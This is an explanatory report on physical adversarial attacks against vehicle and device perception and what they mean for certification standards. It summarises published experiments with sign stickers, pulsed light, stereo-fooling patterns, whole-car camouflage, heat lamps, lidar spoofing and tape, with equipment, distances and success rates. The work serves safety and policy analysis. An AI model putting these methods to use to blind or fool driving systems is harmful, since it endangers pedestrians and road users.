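# Physical Adversarial Attacks on Safety-Critical Perception: Should Certification Standards Change?

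## What is a physical adversarial attack, and what does certification certify?

A physical adversarial attack tries to make a machine misread its surroundings by changing the scene in front of its sensors, or the signal reaching them, without entering its software or network. A standard example is a printed sticker on a stop sign. The target is the perception system, meaning the sensors and software that turn light, radio waves or sound into a description of the surroundings or, in a medical device, of a patient. Certification, as the word is loosely used for cars and medical devices, covers the procedures by which a manufacturer or an authority declares that a product meets written requirements. Much of the difficulty lies in fitting these procedures, which come from safety engineering, together with attacks that come from machine-learning research.

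### How a network detects an object

A camera produces a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A neural network passes these numbers through a long series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Developers set the weights by training the network on labelled images, rather than by writing rules for what a stop sign looks like. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct label.

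A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while a detector also locates objects and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes the step that matters to an attacker, in which the detector generates many candidate boxes and decides which to report. Each candidate has a box confidence (roughly, how likely the box is to contain any object) and a probability for every class of object. The detector reports a stop sign only if both the box confidence and the stop-sign probability pass set thresholds.

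That gives an attacker two aims. A hiding attack pushes one of those numbers below its threshold, so the system misses a real object. An appearing attack raises them where there is no such object, so the system reports one. Hiding a pedestrian risks a collision, while a phantom obstacle can make a car brake hard or sit still in traffic.

Cameras are only one kind of sensor. Lidar fires laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional point cloud from the reflections. Radar does something similar with radio waves, at lower resolution, but it measures speed directly. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) explains that many vehicles fuse these sources, either by combining the raw data or by matching the boxes that each sensor's software produces separately. Planning software uses the result to choose a path, which the controls then follow. Each stage relies on the output of the one before, so an error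 in perception can affect how the vehicle brakes.

### How an attacker finds the error

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The search for one resembles training with the roles swapped: the weights stay fixed and the image changes, in the direction that makes the loss bigger. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem in the form that most later work uses:

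$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, chosen from a set S of allowed perturbations. A common choice of S limits the change in each pixel to an amount too small for a person to notice. The attacker uses derivatives of the loss to decide how to adjust the pixels, just as a developer uses them to adjust the weights. The standard method changes δ by a small step that raises the loss, moves δ back into S if the step took it outside, and repeats.

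This works much less well on physical objects than on image files. If an attacker prints such an image and photographs it from a slightly different angle, the effect often disappears. The attacker also has no control over most of the picture, since a sticker can change part of a sign but not the sky behind it. *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, a study by Hamon and Junklewitz from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, represents this limit with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros marking which pixels the attacker can change. Changes inside the mask may be large and visible, so the attacker aims for a patch that passers-by will ignore, perhaps because it looks like graffiti.

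Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with the changing viewpoint by putting it inside the optimisation. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for a single altered object x′ that works on average across many conditions:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')) \;-\; \lambda\, d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big]$$

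Each t is one way the object might appear in a photograph, given variation in distance, rotation, lighting, sensor noise and the printer's colour accuracy. T is the whole range of these conditions, and E is an average over it. P is the probability the model gives the attacker's chosen label, d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives that difference. The group used this method to make a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

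Averaging over a wider range of conditions usually requires a larger alteration, so a patch meant to work from every angle is harder to disguise. The result also depends on T, the attacker's guess about real-world conditions. When Hamon and Junklewitz rebuilt a later road-sign attack with a different set of simulated conditions, its success rate fell from the published 77.5% to about 55%.

### Threat models

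Whether an attack matters depends on who could carry it out. Security engineers describe that attacker in a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and wants, and what they can access and spend.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sets out the usual scale of attacker knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between. The formulas above need derivatives, and so they need white-box access, which someone outside a car company does not have. Outsiders usually use a transfer attack instead, designing the patch on a model they can inspect and then using it against one they cannot. This often works, at least in part, because models trained for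 the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. An adaptive attack assumes more knowledge, since the attacker designs it around the particular defence or test it has to beat. NIST regards white-box analysis as useful for finding the worst case, even where it is unrealistic.

What the attacker can reach sorts attacks into three routes. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on autonomous driving, separate them as follows:

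| Route | What the attacker changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Objects that any sensor or person could observe | Patches on signs, painted vehicles, odd-shaped objects on the road |
| The signal at the sensor | What one particular sensor receives | Laser pulses into a lidar, false radar echoes, light aimed at a camera |
| The software | The code, the data or the trained model | Malware, tampered training data |

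Physical adversarial attacks are attacks on the scene or the sensor signal. The third route, attacking the software, is ordinary hacking. Some cases are borderline. Shen and colleagues count a translucent film stuck on a camera lens as a sensor attack, though the attacker has to touch the car. About 63% of the attacks in their survey altered the scene, 28% the sensor signal and 11% the software (the categories overlap slightly). Two-thirds of the attacks assumed white-box knowledge.

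The same survey distinguishes model-level success, which means fooling one model on single images, from system-level success, which means changing what the whole product does. Much of the policy argument depends on this distinction, because an attack can achieve the first without the second. A detector may lose a car in one frame while the tracking software continues to follow it using previous frames, or it may miss a sign at a distance where the vehicle doesn't need to react yet. About 90% of the surveyed works measured effects on the component, and only a quarter measured effects on driving.

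There is much less evidence about attackers' costs and motives. Hamon and Junklewitz consider a road-sign scenario in which technically skilled attackers invest considerable resources. They conclude that its likelihood is hard to estimate because no one has good data on such attackers' motives or cost-benefit calculations. This makes the risk hard to estimate too, since they use the standard definition of risk as likelihood multiplied by impact.

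### What an approval attests

Regulations are legally binding. Committees of experts, largely from industry, write standards in the narrower sense, and companies follow them by choice unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory. The foreword to ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), the main security standard for cars, describes its use as "entirely voluntary". In practice the distinction is less clear, because regulators often accept conformity with a standard as evidence that a company has met the law.

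Vehicles are certified in two main ways. Under type approval, which the European Union and Japan use, an authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell the vehicle. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, and the regulator later tests cars already on the market and orders recalls. If a new requirement covered attacks, a type-approval authority could ask for evidence before approving a design, while a US regulator would mostly need a rule that a manufacturer can apply to its own product and an outside laboratory can check.

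Medical devices of moderate or high risk generally go through premarket review by a regulator, though in the European Union, private bodies that governments designate do much of this work. The reviewer reads the manufacturer's file, which covers the device's intended use, the test results, and the analysis of what could go wrong.

An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while it is switched on, and no list of track tests can cover everything it might meet. Regulators and companies have therefore turned to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor judges whether the argument is sound.

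Each of these procedures certifies that a product, or sometimes only the process behind it, meets particular requirements under particular conditions, not that the product is free of danger. A product can follow every rule and pass all of them with a weakness that no requirement covers. Machine-learning papers also use the phrase "certified robustness", which means a mathematical guarantee that a model's output will not change under a defined set of input changes. This is unrelated to regulatory certification.

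### Safety, security and the sticker on the sign

Engineers rightly treat accidents and attacks as separate subjects. Safety engineers deal with causes that have no purpose, such as worn parts, software faults and fog. They can estimate how often these occur and add up the risk. An attacker looks for the one input that fails and supplies it on purpose. In the notation above, a safety record is an average over the conditions a product happens to meet, while an attack is a maximum over the conditions someone can arrange. A million uneventful miles are therefore good evidence about the average but very weak evidence about the maximum. So security engineers ask how feasible an attack is and who would want to carry it out, and they expect the answers to change as tools get cheaper.

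The main international car standards follow this division. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A sticker on a sign causes no malfunction in the usual sense, because the camera, the processor and the network all work as designed.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, looks more promising. It covers hazards from systems that work as built but don't perform well enough, particularly those that rely on complex sensors and algorithms. A detector that misses a stop sign because of graffiti fits well. But the standard excludes "cybersecurity threats" and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Graffiti and an attacker's sticker could produce identical pixels and the same failure, differing only in the person's intent. The July 2026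 working-draft entry for the next edition lists the same exclusions, though these could still change.

The security standard should then apply. It covers the vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their components and interfaces. A camera is such a component, so a manufacturer could reasonably put stickers on its list of threats. But the scope doesn't plainly require this, and the road sign is not part of the vehicle. NIST's taxonomy, by contrast, covers attacks on models and leaves attacks on the computing platform to traditional cybersecurity. The gap between the standards seems to have arisen by default, rather than because anyone decided to leave stickers out.

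The law has a similar gap. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), a paper by lawyers and computer scientists, points out that "hacking" has come to mean breaking into a computer, which someone who misleads a model from outside does not do. The paper argues that a company that fails to anticipate such tricks is as irresponsible as one with inadequate security. This is a claim about what the law should be, and a company could reply that its responsibility depends on how likely and how preventable the tricks are.

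### What "changing the standards" could mean

The mildest change would be for a standard or a regulator's guidance to state that physical adversarial attacks belong in the risk analysis, and to specify which of the related documents covers them. A manufacturer would have to consider attacks that use stickers or laser pulses, but could still conclude, with reasons, that the risk is acceptable. This change would cost little and close the gap in the written requirements, but it might not make systems safer in practice.

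A stronger version would require documented evaluation. The manufacturer would state a threat model, test the product against it, record the results for both the model and the whole system, and give them to a reviewer or keep them for inspection. The outcome would not depend on a score. This approach suits safety cases and premarket files, where someone already reads the manufacturer's arguments, better than self-certification. Its value would depend on how hard the manufacturer tried to break its own product and whether the reviewer could judge that effort.

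The most demanding change is a pass/fail test with fixed attacks, fixed conditions and a minimum score that a product must reach before it can be sold. To write one, a regulator would have to choose the set S and the range T from the formulas above, and a pass would not show that the product resists attacks outside them. NIST notes that the field has repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks later broke. A published test risks the same problem, since manufacturers can tune their products to the patches in it and attackers can also read it.

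## What have laboratory attacks done to cameras, lidar and other sensors?

The best-known early attacks used printed patterns computed to mislead a particular neural network. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 targets the stage before the network, where optics and processing turn a raw signal into an image or a distance. To design a printed pattern, an attacker needs a good guess about the network, but for the newer attacks they often need to know only what kind of sensor the vehicle has.

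### Patterns on signs and roads

A camera records only brightness and colour, so anything that changes how a surface looks can change a neural network's output. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues made a sign classifier misread road signs by putting printed black-and-white stickers on them. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), optimised the stickers to work under realistic viewing conditions. Khan, Islam and Hasan describe later attacks in which a pattern on the road makes software misjudge the lane markings, and the car drifts out of its lane.

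Later sticker research has mostly tried to make the patch harder to notice. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, point out that a sticker works best when it covers the number or symbol on a sign, which is where drivers look. They kept the patch to the sign's rim and trained a second network to match its colour and texture to the background. At best, the patches fooled research classifiers 90% of the time, though these classifiers didn't have to find the sign in a street scene first. Printed versions also worked from several distances and angles.

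Attacks that use light, unlike stickers, leave nothing on the target to find. Many cameras read an image row by row, so a lamp that flickers too fast for the eye to see can put stripes across the picture. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021) used this effect to make an image classifier give labels they chose, with success rates up to 84%. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues reflected infrared laser light off road signs. Cameras without an infrared filter can detect this light, although people can't see it. Ji and colleagues consider such methods expensive and sensitive to the surrounding light.

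### Pulsed light against high-dynamic-range cameras

A high-dynamic-range (HDR) camera captures very bright and very dark areas in one scene by merging several exposures of different lengths. The merging depends on the lighting staying the same across exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsed flashlight to add more light to some exposures than to others. The merged picture can then come out too bright or, more surprisingly, much too dark.

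The group tested seven cameras indoors, with a 2-watt light two metres away. Since any bright light can dazzle a camera, they compared the attack with steady light of the same measured brightness and with random flashing. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light. On a Wyze home-security camera it was about a third. The attack also triggered the Wyze camera's automatic response to darkness in all ten trials, while neither control ever did. Other cameras produced brighter pictures or lost contrast in places.

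One of the seven cameras was not using HDR, but more than a quarter of its frames still lost at least half their brightness, and a few lost 80%. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from strong flashing light in general rather than HDR merging.

The eighth device was a comma 3X, a driver-assistance unit that runs the openpilot software. The car stayed parked, with the light three metres in front of the camera. Openpilot's screen normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object stood in the way. During the attack it showed neither path. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare around them. Domeke and colleagues couldn't observe openpilot's internal state, so they couldn't conclude from the missing path that it had failed to detect the objects.

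In the group's simulations, the attack's effect also dropped sharply beyond about ten metres, and in daylight it stayed below about 8% even at close range. On the iPhone, room light of 27 lux, far dimmer than an office, removed about 90% of the brightness change. An attacker would need to work in darkness, close to the camera and almost directly in front of it.

### Stripes that corrupt stereo depth

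Two cameras mounted side by side record the same object at slightly different positions in their images. The difference, called the disparity, gives the distance:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and d the disparity. To find d, software takes a small piece of the left image and looks along the same row of the right image for the best match. A repeating pattern has several equally good matches. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes the ambiguity as

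$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,\, d+ns)$$

where C is the mismatch at pixel x, s the spacing of the pattern and n any whole number. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 30 cm apart. A car ten metres away then has a disparity of 30 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 20 and 40 match just as well, and these put the car at 15 metres or 7.5 metres.

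The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on a real vehicle by a team led by Sara Rampazzi. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The perception system of the vehicle behind placed part of that car closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, in conventional matching algorithms and in AI models. The university's account gives no success rates or distances, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than that it is reliable.

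Ordinary fences can cause the same error, and Rampazzi regards it as a safety problem even without an attacker. As with graffiti and stickers on a stop sign, the applicable standard would depend on whether someone intended the error.

Repeating a texture alone doesn't always fool the software. *DepthVanish* tested a small patch with a simple repeated texture at seven metres, and the software estimated its distance almost correctly, at 7.1 metres. Leaving regular gaps between the repeated pieces made the attack much stronger, and these patches also fooled a commercial depth camera, Intel's RealSense. The Florida team also found that a small pattern can be enough if the attacker places it well.

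Errors in depth estimation are difficult to measure outdoors. For *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), researchers mounted two industrial cameras on a ground robot, at the height of cameras on an SUV, and drove it towards printed patches, stopping two metres away. The robot had no lidar, so they had to estimate the true depth from images too, which makes the size of the measured errors less certain.

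The attacks described so far used a patch or a projection. *Cheating Stereo Matching* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) presents a texture for a whole vehicle that makes its apparent depth blend into the background. Hiding a vehicle this way is probably more dangerous for anyone inside it than making it appear too close.

### Camouflage against several cameras

Many camera-based driving systems combine images from all around the car into a bird's-eye view, a single map of the surroundings as seen from above. A patch on another car's door does little to hide that car from these systems, because it covers only part of the car and isn't visible from other angles. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier patch on such systems in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* and found that the models detected the patched car about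 as well as one in normal paint.

Their own attack covers the whole car. They rendered a simulated street twice, with the camouflaged car and without it, and compared the two bird's-eye maps that the model produced. They then adjusted the camouflage to make the maps as similar as possible around the car's position:

$$\min_{T}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in M}\, \big|B_i(T) - B_i^{\text{empty}}\big|$$

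T is the texture on the car, B(T) is the map with the car present, B^empty is the map of the empty street, and M is the region around the car. A further term discourages abrupt colour changes so that the texture looks more natural to people. Targeting the map is useful for a transfer attack because systems that differ in their final outputs often build the same kind of map first.

The group optimised the texture on one model, BEVFormer, which took about 20 hours on a single graphics processor. They printed the result, stuck it on a full-size Audi and photographed it with their own multi-camera rig. On average, models that the attack had not used missed the camouflaged car in 51.18% of the cases where they had detected it in normal paint.

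This is a strong result for a transfer attack on a real car, but the detectors in the study were all variants of BEVFormer, and a manufacturer's own network might differ more. The experiment also counted separate views, so it doesn't show how long a moving car would stay hidden.

### Heat against thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, which helps find pedestrians at night or in fog. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists Zoox and Nuro among the companies that have built them into their vehicles. The researchers used a $20 ceramic heat lamp, whose radiation people can't see, to disturb these cameras in three ways.

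One concerns contrast. A thermal camera measures thousands of levels of heat, but the detector usually receives an image with only 256 levels of brightness. Software inside the camera decides how to squeeze the first scale into the second. Normally it gives extra contrast to the parts of the scene that need it. In scenes with a wide spread of temperatures, however, it can fall back to a nearly linear rule:

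$$I_{\text{eq}} = \alpha\, \frac{I - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}} \cdot 255$$

I is the heat recorded at one pixel, and I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest values in the image. The constant α depends on the camera. A hot lamp raises I_max, so everything cooler becomes darker, including a pedestrian on the other side of the image.

At night, a pedestrian crossed at distances of 5 to 12 metres. Without the lamp, three detectors found the pedestrian at least 96% of the time. With the lamp five metres from the camera, they found nobody in the images from two of the three cameras. The group then drove a car at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian standing next to the lamp. The detectors missed the pedestrian in 93% to 100% of images from those two cameras, and in 43% to 78% from the third, which uses a different contrast method.

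These rates depend partly on camera settings. The attack relies on the linear rule, so in the night-time crossing test the researchers configured one camera to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures. Such scenes occur in normal driving. In a public dataset of thermal road images, 19% to 32% met the condition, depending on the camera's threshold.

Another attack exploits recalibration. Every few minutes, the camera corrects for drift by estimating the false heat in each pixel's reading and subtracting it from later images. If a hot object is in view during recalibration, the camera subtracts too much, and a dark shape stays in the picture after the object has gone. With a heat source shaped like a person, the detectors found a pedestrian who wasn't there in at least 55% to 92% of images, depending on the camera, again from a car at 40 km/h. The attacker first has to get close to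 the camera. In the stationary tests, the lamp stood half a metre from two of the cameras and three metres from the other, for 5 to 60 seconds at night. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest that a wait at a traffic light would give enough time.

The last method reflects heat inside the lens to create a ghost image on the opposite side of the picture. It worked well on a stationary camera one or two metres away. When the camera moved, even at 2.5 km/h, the success rate fell to between 24% and 76%. In all these tests the researchers ran detectors on the images afterwards, so these are model-level results that don't cover a vehicle's braking decisions.

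### Lidar, radar and tape

Lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its laser pulses. In early spoofing experiments, attackers fired their own pulses at the receiver, timed to look like echoes, creating points where there was no object. Later work also used lasers to hide real objects. These attacks require specialised equipment and knowledge, and Khan, Islam and Hasan contrast them with camera attacks, which are easier to carry out.

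Passive attacks avoid most of this effort. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, replaced the attacker's laser with a mirror. The mirror deflects the lidar's pulse. If the pulse hits an object and returns by the same path, the lidar places that object behind the mirror, in line with the original beam. If nothing comes back, the mirror leaves a gap in the point cloud.

Gaps in lidar data can also mislead a detector. A real object blocks the laser and leaves an empty "shadow" behind it, and detection networks learn this pattern during training. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues created false shadows with materials that lidar measures poorly, such as mirrored sheets, and tested them at distances from 1 to 14 metres. An attacker would have to place the materials by the road but would not need to aim a laser at a moving car.

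An attacker who can touch the vehicle can also put a particular kind of tape over its lidar or camera. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes this "Perspective-Shift Attack", which researchers from Munich presented at the VehicleSec workshop in August 2026. The name suggests that the tape changes the direction from which light seems to arrive, which would displace objects in the data. Laskov gives no success rates, but he reasonably points out that both sensors are easy to reach from outside and that few owners ever check them for tape.

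Radar sends out a signal of rising frequency and works out distance and speed from how the echo differs from that signal. According to Khan, Islam and Hasan, forged signals have created phantom obstacles, hidden real vehicles and changed a vehicle's apparent speed. Reflective objects, such as those wrapped in metal foil, can also mislead radar without the attacker needing a transmitter.

### Why combining sensors helps, and how attackers get around it

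If an attacker creates a phantom car for the lidar, the camera still shows an empty road, so a system that matches the two sensors' bounding boxes can reject the phantom. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tested this systematically and found that such fusion filters out simple lidar spoofing. To defeat this check, the attacker has to make the false evidence agree across sensors, which takes more knowledge of the scene and often more equipment.

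The same work describes an easier attack. A single camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly, so the attacker can put false lidar points in front of or behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight. When projected onto the camera image, these points fall inside the box around the real car, so the two sensors appear to agree. This is called the frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that one camera box covers. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack worked on six perception architectures, some using lidar alone and some combining it with a camera, and evaded three specialised defences.

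Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) suggested that cars might need three-dimensional cameras to be fully protected. The Florida results show that stereo depth is also vulnerable. Stereo cameras would still add some protection, because an attacker would have to fool them and the lidar at once, with matching errors.

Khan, Islam and Hasan cite experiments in which a single object interfered with camera, lidar and radar at the same time and got past the checks between them. They also ran a digital simulation of a combined attack, in which an infrared laser and false lidar points produced a phantom in the same place. The simulation does not show whether anyone could align the two signals on a moving vehicle.

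Fusion can also fail when only one sensor is under attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues added heat effects they had measured to the thermal images in a public dataset, left the ordinary images unchanged, and tested two models that combine both. Average precision for pedestrians, scored from 0 to 1, had been at least 0.94 in both models. It fell by 0.80 in one and 0.31 in the other. Attempts to create false pedestrians through recalibration succeeded at most 56% and 70% of the time, compared with up to 100% against detectors that used thermal images alone. The ordinary camera clearly helped, but the models had learned to rely on the thermal images to detect pedestrians.

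Combining sensors does not help when only the cameras can capture the information. Domeke and colleagues point out that lidar and radar may not recover the text on a sign, the colour of a traffic light or the lane markings. An attack on any of these has to fool only the cameras, unless the vehicle can check what they detect against a stored map.

### What researchers have and haven't studied

Researchers have studied attacks on some sensors far more than on others. Khan, Islam and Hasan classified 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles published between 2019 and 2025. Cameras and lidar account for 17 studies each, radar for 7, and systems that combine sensors for another 7. In 41 of the 48 studies, the attacker manipulates the data going into the perception system, and in only 6 does the attacker interfere with the step that combines data from different sensors.

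Black-box studies mostly concern cameras, while lidar and radar studies generally assume the attacker has white-box access, so the evidence that an outsider could succeed is better for cameras. Most of the 48 studies relied on recorded data or simulation, and only a minority included physical tests.

The heat and pulsed-light experiments cover some of what was missing, since they used real sensors and needed no knowledge of the detector. The survey's sensor categories don't include thermal cameras. A regulator choosing test attacks from this literature would find plenty of material on stickers and lidar spoofing, but much less on radar or on vehicles that combine three kinds of sensor.

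The table compares the main experiments. Their success rates are based on different units, such as frames, images or detected vehicles, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous attack.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a sign's rim (Ji and colleagues) | Reaching the sign | Printed sticker | Research classifiers | Up to 90% success |
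| Pulsed light (Domeke and colleagues) | A few metres in front of the camera, in low light | Pulsed flashlight | Eight camera devices, including a comma 3X in a parked car | Up to 50% of frames at least 80% darker; no path on openpilot's screen |
| Repeated pattern (University of Florida) | A surface that the stereo cameras face | Projector | Several sensors and depth models; a test vehicle | Part of a car appeared closer; no rates given |
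| Whole-car camouflage (Lyu and colleagues) | Control of the car to be hidden | Printed covering | Research models | 51% average success on models not used in the design |
| Heat, through contrast (Bhupathiraju and colleagues) | Roadside, or the vehicle ahead | $20 heat lamp | Three commercial thermal cameras with research detectors | Pedestrian missed in 43% to 100% of images at 40 km/h |
| Heat, through recalibration (Bhupathiraju and colleagues) | Half a metre to three metres from the camera, at the right time | Shaped heat source | The same cameras and detectors | False pedestrian in at least 55% to 92% of images at 40 km/h |
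| False lidar shadows (Kobayashi and colleagues) | The roadside | Mirrored or similar sheets | Lidar object detectors | Gaps in the point cloud can mislead detection; tests from 1 to 14 m |
| Tape over the optics (Laskov) | Touching the vehicle | Tape | Lidar and camera | No rates given |
| Frustum attack (Duke University) | Line of sight to the lidar | Laser spoofer | Six research architectures | Defeated lidar-only and camera-lidar systems |

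## Do the attacks work on cars on sale and on complete driving systems?

Most laboratory attacks target neural networks that anyone can download. To affect a real vehicle, an attacker has to fool a perception system they can't inspect, and the error has to last long enough to change how the vehicle drives. Researchers have tested the first requirement on a few production cars and the second almost entirely in simulators.

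### Early tests on single cars

The best-known early tests used Teslas. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab put small stickers on a road and led a Tesla on Autopilot towards the opposite lane. In 2020 researchers at McAfee stuck a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign, and older Teslas with a Mobileye camera system read it as 85 mph. A newer Mobileye camera did not make the same mistake.

Academic researchers rarely tried their attacks on production cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six earlier projects that used physical patches or posters to hide signs or create false ones. Researchers tested a commercial vehicle in only two of these projects, a Tesla in one and an unnamed model in the other, and they tried each attack only once.

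### Four production cars

Wang and colleagues then ran a larger test on four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Each car has traffic sign recognition, which reads signs with a camera and displays them to the driver. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, so the test had five functions to attack.

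The group chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models: RP2, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues, who had reported success against one commercial car. The group designed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, without access to the cars' software. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions made 30 combinations.

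The tests took place on a car park roof on sunny afternoons. For each combination, the group drove towards the altered sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign as the car passed it.

| Car and sign | Attacks tried | Attacks that worked | Does the car store a sign it can no longer see? |
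|---|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2, stop | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C2, 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C3, 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4, 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, the original papers generally counted single video frames, while the car test counted whole approaches to a sign, so part of the drop comes from a stricter definition of success.

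The published transfer rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. Jia and colleagues' attack had the highest rate, 89.8%, and failed on every car. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but one version of it worked on C2 every time.

The average may be the wrong number for a regulator to look at, because an attacker who wants to hide stop signs from one car model can try several patches and keep whichever works. Judged by the most effective patch, one of the five functions failed against designs from 2018 and 2019.

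### Why a car's memory matters

Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is a feature they call spatial memorisation. Once the car has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has driven past that place. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object for less than three seconds after it stops detecting it.

The group tested for this feature by parking each car, showing it a normal sign for one or three seconds, and then hiding the sign. They waited 20 to 60 seconds before driving past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still responded to the sign in every run, even after a minute, but C1 never did.

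With this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign. An appearing attack has to work only once. The group turned this into two new measures of success, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. In simplified form they are:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j \qquad\quad \text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j) \qquad\quad m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

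Here h is the chance that a hiding attack works at moment j, and a is the chance that an appearing attack works at that moment. The number of moments, m, depends on the distance d at which the car can normally detect the sign, the car's speed v, and the time t the car needs to store a detection.

Suppose there are ten such moments. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment must work at all ten, and the chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment has to work only once, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The appearing attack is therefore nearly twice as likely to succeed overall, despite its much lower success rate at each moment.

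This example assumes that the outcomes at each moment are independent. On a real road, glare that spoils a patch at one moment will probably spoil it at the next too. If all ten outcomes were perfectly linked, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. The true odds for each attack probably lie between those for independent outcomes and those for perfectly linked ones.

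The group rescored the older attacks on research models with the new measures. Against six detectors that the attackers had not designed for, the three hiding attacks worked in 39.1% of frames on average, but scored only 12.6% on SysHA. Even when the attackers had full knowledge of the model, RP2 fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, largely because it worked in only 10% of frames taken five to ten metres from the sign. The new measures can also change how the attacks rank. The hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* did better than the same paper's appearing attack when judged by frames, but on the new measures, against unfamiliar detectors, it scored 12.4% and the appearing attack scored 64.2%.

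The idea is plausible, but it doesn't explain the results on the four cars very well. All six attacks failed on C1, which has no such memory, while C2 missed the stop sign despite having it. Something else must differ between these systems, perhaps the detectors. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential factor and say they couldn't find the others because the cars' software is closed.

The low speed of the test also matters because, by the formula above, a slower car has more chances to detect a sign. If a car can detect the sign from 50 metres and needs a full second to store it, it gets about 22 chances at 5 mph but only three at 35 mph. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time on each chance would then succeed over the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and 73% of the time at 35 mph. The car-park test may therefore understate how well hiding attacks work on an ordinary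 road, at least against cars with this kind of memory.

### What four anonymous cars can't show

The public doesn't know which cars these were. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the group named five candidates: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. It never tested one of the five. The group told C2's manufacturer about the two successful attacks. Outsiders can't check whether a fix followed, or whether the weakness lies in a component that other brands also buy.

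Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This looks too high, because they counted all sales from five brands, including one they didn't test, and assumed that every model from a brand behaves like the one they listed. Toyota accounts for more than two-fifths of the total, so the estimate nearly halves if the Camry is the model they didn't test.

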